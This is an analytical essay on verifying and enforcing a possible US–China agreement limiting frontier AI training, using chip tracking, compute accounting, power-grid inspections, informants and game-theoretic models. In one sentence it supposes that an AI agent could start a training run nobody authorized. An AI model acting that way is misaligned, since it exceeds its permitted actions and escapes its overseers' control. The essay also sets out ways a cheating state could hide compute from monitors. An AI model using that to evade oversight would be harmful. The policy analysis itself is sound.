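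Chips could eventually report their own locations. A chip would answer messages from servers at known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was, since no signal travels faster than light. The chip would sign each answer with a secret digital key to prove its identity. A cheater who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else, so this method requires chips that are much harder to tamper with than today's.

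The bigger gap is the chips already sold. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million are 1.1 million attributed to China and 3.4 million belonging to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these but would leave about a million unaccounted for. If they were all as powerful as H100s, a million chips would be about 35 times the 29,000 needed to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. A million is a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, since no single cheater is likely to have them all.

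Inspectors could look for hidden chips remotely, through satellite images and records of electricity use. Both methods work much better on large sites than on small ones.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power needed | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | An industrial-scale power supply and cooling plant |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building that size |
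| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on something the size of a shipping container |

Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point". For satellite images, they put it at around 10,000 H100-equivalents. An image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Clymer's test was a single study with public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

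The breaking point also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity records would show a large load that hardly varies between day and night, but inspectors need the utility's cooperation to see them, and a government could generate its own power. The 2025 version of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for a secret site with 100,000 H100s.

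### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors can enter a declared data center, count the chips and watch who comes and goes. They are much less likely to catch a state in the act of cheating because, as SIPRI observed, no state will knowingly let foreigners discover a violation on its territory. Inspections are still useful because they force a cheater to build a second, secret site, which is expensive and might be discovered.

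A data center full of declared chips could still be training a prohibited model. "Compute accounting" is meant to detect this. The operator keeps a record of every job, inspectors calculate how much computing time the chips could have supplied, and the operator has to account for enough of it that the rest couldn't have trained a prohibited model. For example, 50,000 H100s supply 5 million chip-days in 100 days, and a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million. If the country had only one such data center, the operator would have to account for a little over 40 percent of its time. If it had ten and could link them for a single training run, each would have to account for about 94 percent.

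Inspectors also have to check that the record is true. They could pick a few pieces of declared work, rerun them on a computer they trust and see whether the results match. A cheater might write code that passes these spot checks while doing something else, or claim that legitimate jobs took more computing than they did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists both as unsolved problems.

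Repeating a company's work would normally mean seeing its secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a way around this:

1. As each job runs, trusted hardware calculates a short string of characters from its code and data. The string reveals nothing about them, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them later. Cryptographers call this a commitment.
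2. Inspectors choose which jobs to check, and the operator sends the code and data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data center that both governments have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the strings, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

The strings could come from security features inside the AI chips, which some leading chips already have. But Beijing may not trust a chip designed by Nvidia, or Washington one designed by Huawei, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it. Adding new features would also take years, because companies would have to design and manufacture new chips and replace the old ones.

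The alternative is to put devices on the network cables between chips. These can use older, simpler processors that both governments could make together or examine. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy such devices in as little as several months of focused work, though they admit the difficulty and cost of doing this on a large scale are unknown. Scher and Thiergart estimate one version could be ready for retrofitting to existing chips in under two years. Baker and colleagues add a third option, sensors that measure power use and other physical signs of how hard the chips are working.

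A cruder method limits the connections between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow link to the outside. The link can carry text to customers but is too slow for the chips to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. A cheater could get around the limit with training methods that let distant groups of chips work separately and exchange updates only occasionally, and these methods are improving.

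Harack and colleagues judged that governments couldn't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. For AI weapons, they rated verification "very limited" now and only "limited" after the same effort. Their forecast for data centers is fairly robust because they deliberately assumed conditions that make verification harder, including rapid algorithmic progress, easy training across many sites and heavy use of AI by spies and soldiers. But it depends on governments making the effort. Without it, Baker and colleagues expect cheaters could get around both the chip features and the external devices.

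An agreement signed soon would therefore have to use cruder methods. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Where inspectors can't tell what chips are doing, Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching the chips off and checking that they stay off. That would be easy to verify, but it would make the agreement far more costly for any country that uses those chips in its economy.

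### Informants, interviews and spies

The methods governments could use soonest rely on information from people. Baker and colleagues favor whistleblower programs, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewards and asylum for informants and their families. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers and look for contradictions between their accounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows inspectors to interview staff at chemical plants.

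A cheater can respond by keeping the team small, choosing loyal people and threatening their families. Interviewees can lie, and scientists haven't shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Informants may also come forward too late. Western governments learned the true scale of the Soviet germ weapons program only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for well over a decade, so the discovery came far too late to pass Nitze's test.

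Intelligence agencies can look for cheating without the rival's permission by intercepting messages, recruiting agents, hacking into networks and following payments for chips. But a government may be unable to prove an accusation to other countries without revealing how it knows. A "challenge inspection" would help. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so nobody knows how well it would work between great powers.

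Washington and Beijing would face different problems in detecting cheating. American agencies would have fewer chips to find, but they would be searching in a secretive country that punishes informants severely. Chinese agencies could learn a great deal from American newspapers, company reports and employees who talk freely. But the United States has about seven times as much compute, so Beijing would have far more legitimate activity to check and might worry most about a prohibited project inside a declared data center. Chinese officials would also want to know what American intelligence agencies were running in their own data centers, and those agencies would be among the least willing to let them in.

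### What several methods add up to

A cheater has to evade every method, while the other side needs only one to work. Suppose that power monitoring has a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, informants a 40 percent chance and intelligence a 50 percent chance. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21,

so the chance that at least one exposes it is 79 percent. After two years at the same rates, it is 1 − 0.21², or about 96 percent.

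The Arms Control Association makes a similar calculation about secret nuclear tests. It lists six things a cheater must do, such as trapping radioactive gas and hiding the excavated earth from satellites. With a 90 percent chance of success at each, the cheater would get away with one test about half the time and with three tests only about 15 percent of the time. Negotiators used the same logic during the Cold War. *New START Verification* (Thielmann 2010) describes how they deliberately made some measures in the 1991 START treaty overlap, so that no single failure would leave one side unable to monitor the other.

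Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification (chip features, network devices, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence) as "largely independent", but a determined government could weaken several of them at once. For example, if China moved a project to a remote military base with its own generator and carefully vetted staff, power monitoring, informants and intelligence would all become less effective. Independence is more plausible for technical faults, since a bug in a chip doesn't make an informant less willing to talk.

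Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the rival can hide a project so well that all three methods fail, while the methods' average success rates stay at 30, 40 and 50 percent. Their success rates against less well hidden projects must then be about 43, 57 and 71 percent. At least one method exposes those projects 93 percent of the time, so the overall chance of exposure is 0.7 × 0.93, or 65 percent. A second year now raises that chance only to about 70 percent, and it can never go higher, because more time doesn't help against a project that none of the methods can detect.

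False alarms are the other problem. Suppose that each method also has a 10 percent chance per year of raising an alarm about a country that is complying, perhaps because a new aluminum smelter uses power like a data center. With three independent methods, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. The table shows how likely it is that the rival is cheating after an alarm, if the chance was 10 percent before any alarm, and how that changes if the government waits for two methods to agree.

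| When the government acts | Chance of catching a cheater | Chance of accusing a complying rival | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After any one alarm | 79% | 27% | 24% |
| After two methods agree | 35% | 3% | 58% |

If the government acts on any alarm, about three in four of its accusations will be false. SIPRI warned in 1985 that a system that is too sensitive to possible violations becomes overloaded with ambiguities and undermines the confidence it is supposed to build. But if the government waits for two methods to agree, it will miss most violations. It is probably best to treat the first alarm as a reason to look more closely, by questioning the other government or requesting a challenge inspection, and to make an accusation only if the answer is unsatisfactory. This takes time, though, and the government may not have long to respond.

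### How long a secret project could stay hidden

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate. It considers a cheater who avoids large data centers by spreading a training run over many sites with 16 H100s each, the largest cluster that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. Each site uses about 26 kilowatts, including cooling, which is as much as 20 American homes use. Such a site would stand out on its own meter because it runs at full power day and night, so a careful cheater would put it behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much electricity.

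Parshall estimates that the United States has about 235,000 places that could host such a site, and that a run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 sites to finish within two years. About 2,650 random inspections a year would then have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within those two years. If the inspections are evenly spaced and all the sites operate from the start, the chance reaches 50 percent in under six months. By comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

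A smaller run would be harder to detect. A run of 10^25 operations would need only about 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance of finding one of them. In the worst case Parshall considers, where small sites can hide inside much larger businesses, they would have to make about 40,000 visits a year for the smaller run and 6,700 for the larger one. Inspections would therefore be less effective at enforcing a treaty with a low ceiling, which algorithmic progress may make necessary.

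Finishing sooner wouldn't help the cheater much. A run that finished in a quarter of the time would need about four times as many sites, so inspectors working at the same pace would have about the same chance of finding one before the run ended. More sites also mean more people who know. Parshall expects each site to need a technician's visit about once a year, and electricians and the host's own staff might notice something odd.

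Some evidence suggests that this kind of search works. Cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at up to about 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the power it sent to each area with the power its meters recorded there, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

But Parshall assumes that the inspectors can trust the meter readings, that the chips use power from the grid, and that every visit to a guilty site finds the chips. The first assumption is reasonable when a government is looking for a rogue company, but not when the government itself is cheating. Beijing could alter a Chinese utility's records or tell the host when inspectors were coming. The estimate is therefore better evidence that each government could police its own companies than that it could catch the other government cheating.

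A government's own secret project is probably easiest to detect early on. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that even in an extreme case, a training center on the seabed with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s could stay completely hidden once it was running. Other countries would be more likely to notice the construction, if their satellites were watching shipyards and cable-laying ships. They would also be more likely to notice repairs, because large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance. A mine would be a more practical hiding place because technicians could reach the chips easily and the builders could pass off the digging as ordinary mining.

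If this is right, the yearly chance of detection isn't constant, unlike in the example with three methods. It would be highest while the builders were pouring concrete and diverting chips, and would then fall. A secret site finished before the agreement was signed would already be past that period. Each government would therefore want to know what the other had built in the years before signing, as well as what it built afterwards.

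### The objection from software

Skeptics' more basic objection is that all these methods are designed to find chips, while much of AI's progress comes from ideas. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those advances with less computing capacity than eight H100s. A cluster that small would fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

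Better algorithms also make hidden data centers more useful. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100s today, and that satellites can reliably find sites with 10,000 or more. If algorithms improve threefold per year, the figure Parshall uses for current conditions, a cheater could get the same capability from 10,000 H100s in about two years. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of verification.

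Scher replies that having an idea takes far less computing than finding out whether it works at the frontier. Industry researchers report that many techniques look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. A secret team with eight chips could produce a long list of promising ideas, but it would need a much bigger and more visible cluster to learn which ones were worth using. The study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 supports both sides, because the other half of the advances took more computing.

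An agreement could also restrict the research itself. Scher lists 28 ways to check such a ban, including AI systems that read a laboratory's code and report only violations, full-time auditors, and tests for unexplained jumps in a model's abilities. Probably only tens of thousands of people worldwide would need to be watched. Scher guesses that if governments made the research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. Parshall uses 50 percent a year for algorithmic progress under a strict treaty. At that rate, the fall in chips needed from 100,000 to 10,000 would take almost six years instead of two.

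The ban would do less to stop a government that ran the secret research itself, since its scientists would have legal protection and probably a sense of patriotic duty. It would also work less well as AI systems take over the research, because a government can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, and the copies won't defect. Scher sees one advantage for inspectors, since people would have fewer legal and moral objections to constant surveillance of an AI system than of a human scientist, but this helps only with the systems inspectors know about.

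## What happens after a violation is found

Detecting a violation doesn't by itself harm the violator. The strategist Fred Iklé made this point in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, when American officials were preoccupied with detecting secret nuclear tests. He asked, "After detection—what?" In a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), he had argued that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. A rival that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

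Iklé expected the reaction to a violation to be weak, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*. He thought the injured government might care more about its other long-term policies than about punishing something already done. World opinion wouldn't help much, because people forget quickly. Sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than a reckless one, and would be hard to keep up. The evidence would also have to convince the public, although much of it would be secret. SIPRI doubted that most people could judge monitoring technology for themselves, even if governments published everything about it.

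Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. A restorative response puts the injured country back where it would have been with no agreement, for instance by restarting a weapons program. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than it would have been with no agreement. He thought restoration was a poor deterrent, because a country that cheats gains if it isn't caught and, if it is, ends up no worse off than if there had been no agreement.

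That is a little too pessimistic, since a cheater who gets caught also loses the agreement, which it may have valued. Suppose that China, on the earlier scale of 0 to 100, values a deal that both sides keep at 80, successful cheating at 100 and an open race at 50. Let d be the chance that Washington catches the cheating in time and goes back to racing. Cheating is then worth 50d + 100(1 − d) on average, which is less than 80 if d is above 40 percent. But if China values the race at 75, d has to be above 80 percent. Restoration can therefore deter a government that much prefers the deal to a race, but deterring one that only slightly prefers it requires a harsher penalty.

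### What makes a response credible

The injured government has to be able to respond. After a long pause, its researchers may have taken other jobs, and its data centers may be busy serving customers. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows 12 months. A government that let its capacity decline might not be able to rebuild it before the response window closed.

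A government that finds a violation also has to prefer acting to tolerating it, and the rival has to believe this. Small violations are the easiest to tolerate, so a careful cheater may exceed the limit a little at a time. Washington might have a trade deal with Beijing that it doesn't want to lose over one secret data center. Iklé thought that governments could deter cheating only by showing they were ready to spend more on defense and risk a faster arms race. This is awkward for an AI agreement, because a government that signed because it feared an AI race would have to threaten to resume it.

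A government willing to respond to a violation can still act too late. Inspectors can watch a country destroy a banned missile, but the weights of a banned model fit on a few storage drives, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. The government therefore has to stop the training run before it finishes, or limit what the rival can do with the model afterwards, for example by reducing the number of chips available to run it.

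### The possible responses

| Response | Does it exist? | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming one's own program | Yes | Days if staff and chips are ready, otherwise months | Brings back the race |
| Suspending the benefits of the deal | Only if the deal provides some | Days | The rival keeps what it has already received |
| Tightening export controls | Yes | Days to impose, but months or years to have much effect | Leaves the rival its existing chips and models |
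| Sanctions that return automatically | Used against Iran, but not for AI | About a month | Other countries may ignore them |
| Halting the rival's chips | Only proposed | Possibly minutes | Misses hidden chips and invites abuse |
| Sabotage or force | Yes | Hours to months | Could start a war between nuclear powers |

Most proposals combine several of these responses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Enforcement would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to disrupting the violator's AI development. This is more plausible against a smaller country than against the United States or China, because those two would jointly run the agreement's executive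 council, and a visa ban would do little to persuade a great power to give up a lead in superintelligence.

A threat to suspend benefits is more credible, because the injured government only has to stop providing them. Washington could, for example, license a batch of chips to China every quarter if inspectors had reported no violation. It would have to keep the batches small, since it couldn't take back delivered chips.

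Export controls are available now, but they are a weaker threat if Washington has already imposed most of them. McGuire's policy of maximum pressure would leave few restrictions to add after a violation, unless Washington relaxed some existing ones as part of the deal. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) argue that more controls only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. Beijing has similar leverage through rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It restricted exports of seven of them in April 2025 in response to American tariffs, and some carmakers had to halt production within two months.

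The best-known automatic sanctions come from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can normally veto sanctions, but under this deal the old sanctions would return 30 days after a participant complained of a serious violation, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto therefore couldn't protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on schedule in September, but Russia and China refused to recognize them. Washington and Beijing have no UN sanctions on each other to bring back, so they would have to write their own penalties into an agreement, such as tariffs that returned a month after a complaint. This would spare leaders a decision they tend to put off, but it would also automatically punish a wrongly accused country.

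Technical means could be much faster. Of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include kill switches, which stop a chip on command, and some include offline licensing. A licensed chip stops unless it receives a new license at regular intervals, so a government that controlled the licenses for its rival's chips could halt them by not issuing new licenses. No government has such a system. It couldn't stop hidden chips, and a government with the chips in its own buildings would have time to tamper with them. Neither government would want the other to be able to shut down its banks and hospitals during a crisis over Taiwan. Cutting the power is simpler, since the operator of a monitored data center can do it from a single point, but the operator will probably obey its own government if that government is the violator.

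The threat of sabotage or force may restrain both countries even without an agreement, but it is poorly suited to enforcing a precise limit. A government might risk war to stop a rival's bid for dominance, but not to punish a training run 20 percent over the limit, and the rival would know this.

### Why enforceable deals can be harder to reach

Most of these responses threaten future losses, so they work best against governments that care about the future. Many political scientists concluded that rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time should find it easier to cooperate. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) showed that a long shared future can also delay an agreement, because governments have to settle on terms before they can enforce them.

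In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. Each prefers a different one and can hold out for it, while both bear the cost of having no deal. Once one gives in, the deal begins and either can cheat. The cheater gains until the other side detects the violation and responds, after which cooperation ends for good. A state keeps the deal if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)].

- Δ is the lag between the start of cheating and the response.
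- r is the rate at which the state discounts the future. If it is 0.1, benefits a year away count for about 10 percent less.
- a is the yearly gain from cheating.
- c is the yearly cost of having no cooperation.
- z is the yearly value of the deal to that state.

If neither state gives in immediately, the average time they spend holding out is

T = (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x and y are the values of the better and worse deals to a state, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' costs of having no deal. Suppose that a is 2, both costs are 1, and each deal gives one side 0.7 and the other 0.3.

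| | Longest lag at which both comply | Average time spent holding out |
|---|---|---|
| Patient governments (r = 0.1) | 5.7 years | 18 months |
| Impatient governments (r = 1) | 7 months | 2 months |

Patient governments can enforce a deal even if responses to violations take years, because neither wants to lose decades of cooperation. But they also bargain harder, because better terms would benefit them for decades. An even split is easier to enforce than a lopsided deal. With an even split, impatient governments would comply with a response lag of up to eight months instead of seven.

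A government that expects the AI race to be decided within a few years is closer to the second row, so it would need to detect violations and respond quickly. The real limit is probably shorter than seven months, because the cheater in Fearon's model gains only until the other side responds, while a lead in AI might last after the response. Governments that want an agreement to last for decades should expect a long fight over the terms. This prediction is less certain if they can compromise, since Fearon found that models with many possible compromises give conflicting answers.

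Fearon also expects that when governments see no way to enforce a deal, they will avoid negotiating, discuss how to make enforcement possible, or make vague commitments for political reasons. The understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 looks like a vague commitment. Lawder and Chiacu reported it on November 20 in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Eight days later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

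### Russia's 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty prohibited ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Russia built one anyway, the 9M729, and the United States left the treaty about 11 years after it first suspected a violation. Most of the dates behind that figure come from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

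| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins developing the missile in secret |
| 2008 | The United States notices suspicious activity |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration begins to tell members of Congress |
| 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| November 2016 | The treaty's dispute commission meets but makes no progress |
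| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile |
| December 2017 | The commission meets again, and Washington announces military research and economic measures |
| October 20, 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will leave |
| February 2, 2019 | Washington suspends its participation and gives six months' notice |
| August 2, 2019 | The treaty ends |

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) explains how Russia disguised the tests. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it planned to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. The Diplomat (2018)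 suggests this is partly why the Obama administration didn't publish a "smoking gun" earlier.

According to Coats, Russia spent five years denying the violation, asking for details that would reveal how the Americans had detected it, and accusing the United States of violations of its own. It acknowledged the missile only after an American official publicly named it in November 2017, and then insisted that its range was legal. In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military officers. American officials objected that a stationary canister couldn't show how far the missile flew.

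Besides the disputed evidence, the United States delayed because the Obama administration thought the treaty still served American interests and hoped to bring Russia back into compliance. The violation also didn't seem to require a quick response. Defense Secretary James Mattis said in 2017 that it wouldn't give Russia a "significant military advantage", although he considered it a threat to allies. When the United States finally left, it mostly regained the freedom to build missiles the treaty had banned. It tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended, but Russia kept the 9M729.

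The same delay would be disastrous for an AI agreement. Even if Washington responded ten times as fast, it would take 13 months, while estimates of the American lead over China in late 2026 ranged from six to nine months. The INF commission's two meetings about the missile were also 13 months apart. In that time, a Chinese lab that cheated while American labs paused might overtake them. Washington would probably act faster against a violation that frightened it more than the 9M729 did, but its rival would also have more to gain from stalling.

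### A response that worked for a while

Washington had more success with North Korea in 1994. Two years earlier, international inspectors had found signs that the country had made more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused further inspections, announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the spring of 1994 removed fuel from its reactor that contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The United States sought UN sanctions and planned a possible strike on the nuclear site, but also offered fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons. That October, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program. According to Roberts, the chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions were instrumental.

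The freeze lasted about eight years, although North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium in the meantime. It helped that the fuel had to cool for months before North Korea could extract the plutonium, and that the country wanted things Washington could provide. The Soviet Union also wanted something from Washington when it agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, since the United States had refused to sign a new treaty on long-range weapons until the radar was gone. Russia, by contrast, probably wanted to be free of the INF Treaty, so the threat to end it put little pressure on Russia.

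### False accusations, accidents and dispute bodies

A government can also be wrong about a violation. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins, called "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Some scientists concluded the yellow spots in Southeast Asia were bee droppings. Roberts thinks this episode, and the weak evidence used to justify the American bombing of a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant in 1998, made allies doubt later accusations. But he adds that other governments may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to help punish the accused state.

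An accuser may be right that a violation occurred but wrong about who is responsible. A company could exceed a training limit without telling its government, or an AI agent could start a training run that nobody had authorized. A government that learns of such a violation can shut the run down and report it, which should count in its favor. If it refuses to investigate, the accuser has more reason to suspect that the government is involved.

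Dispute bodies let governments sort out such cases in private, before public accusations make backing down embarrassing. The 1972 arms agreements between Washington and Moscow created a Standing Consultative Commission for this purpose. Soviet officials complained there that shelters over American missile silos blocked their satellites' view, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. Other bodies, such as the one that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, can also send inspectors.

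No commission can make a determined violator confess, and the violator can use endless meetings to stall. An AI agreement could limit this by setting deadlines. For example, the accused government might have 14 days to explain itself and another 30 to admit inspectors. Meanwhile, the accuser could recall researchers and reserve chips, steps it could easily reverse. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the accuser could resume training after 44 days. A false alarm would then lead to an inspection rather than the end of the agreement.

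The United States and China have no body like this for AI, only the incident channel from their September summit. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not part of the talks when Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials that month. Leaving out export controls probably made the proposal easier to accept, but they are the subject Beijing complains about most.

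EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of November 17, public statements still hadn't explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Those details matter even though the two countries haven't yet agreed on any limit to enforce. Officials who have worked through a few accidents together would be more likely to recognize an honest explanation when one of them makes a serious accusation.

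## How long an agreement can hold: monitoring, temptation and time

Even if both governments comply, an agreement can become harder to enforce over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates when that would happen in a simple case. A leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to pause for 36 months. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research and keep adding chips, which they can use to serve customers. At each review date, the governments decide whether the agreement is still worth having.

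### Two bounds on monitoring

Each government gets one of four payoffs, C, R, S or T. The first three mean the same as in the break-even formula, though on a different scale, and T is new.

| Outcome for a government | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both keep the pause (C) | 2.5 |
| It breaks out in secret and gets away with it (T) | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances (S) | 0.6 |

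Gan derives these payoffs from simpler assumptions. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and full control over the outcome is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A race is therefore worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 to each country, and breaking out while the other pauses is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries would race.

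Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times per month that it would expose a cheater. If the response window is w months long, the chance that monitoring misses a breakout for the whole window is e^(−mw). A cheater who gets away with it receives T. A cheater who gets caught receives R, because the other side starts racing again. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

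C ≥ e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R.

Subtracting R from both sides and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w.

With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. The follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, so w is 12 and the lower bound is 0.383/12 = 0.032 findings a month.

The upper bound comes from the price. Each unit of monitoring costs each country 27, on the same scale as the payoffs. A government will sign only if C − 27m is at least R, so

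m ≤ (C − R) / 27 = 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month.

The lower bound is below the upper one, so an agreement is possible at the start. Monitoring that works lowers each country's payoff by at least 0.86, leaving it with at most 1.64, compared with 1.0 from a race.

This monitoring has only a 32 percent chance of exposing a breakout in time. That is enough to deter the follower, because getting caught would lower its payoff by 1.5, from 2.5 to 1.0, while success would raise it by only 0.7, to 3.2. With a 68 percent chance of success, the expected gain and the expected loss are both about 0.48, so the follower has nothing to gain from cheating.

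If the follower tries anyway, it will succeed 68 percent of the time. Its leaders might try because they overestimate their chances or value dominance more than Gan assumes. To hold the chance of success to 10 percent, the two countries would need at least ln(10)/12 = 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what they are willing to pay for. The most monitoring they would pay for gives only a 49 percent chance of detection, slightly below what intelligence agencies call "medium confidence". In this example, the countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but not enough to reliably stop one that doesn't.

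### Why time runs out

The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because much of its progress comes from the leader. Gan takes both figures from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because China relies heavily on distilling American models and using American algorithms. In Gan's model, this borrowing initially accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. The follower has less and less to borrow as it approaches the leader, so it has to cover the last part of the gap through its own research.

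That research gets faster as chips accumulate. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so the speed doubles every year. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same while both comply, but the later a breakout starts, the less time it takes to close the gap.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for it |
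|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, monitoring costs so much that both countries would rather race. The two bounds meet at month 18.9, when the response window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. After that the agreement has no support, although nobody has cheated and the leader's advantage has not changed. A government that watched only the gap between the two countries' models would miss the change.

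The date moves a great deal when Gan changes the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month with support |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never has support |
| Responding takes one month | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
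| The leader would get 55 percent of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never has support |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement has support almost to the end. A breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the pause is due to end, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the most both sides would pay for is 0.028 findings a month, too few to deter a breakout even on the first day.

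Slow responses also shorten the life of an agreement, by about four months for each of the first two months of delay. A 44-day dispute procedure, like the one suggested above, would therefore shorten the agreement by between four and eight months.

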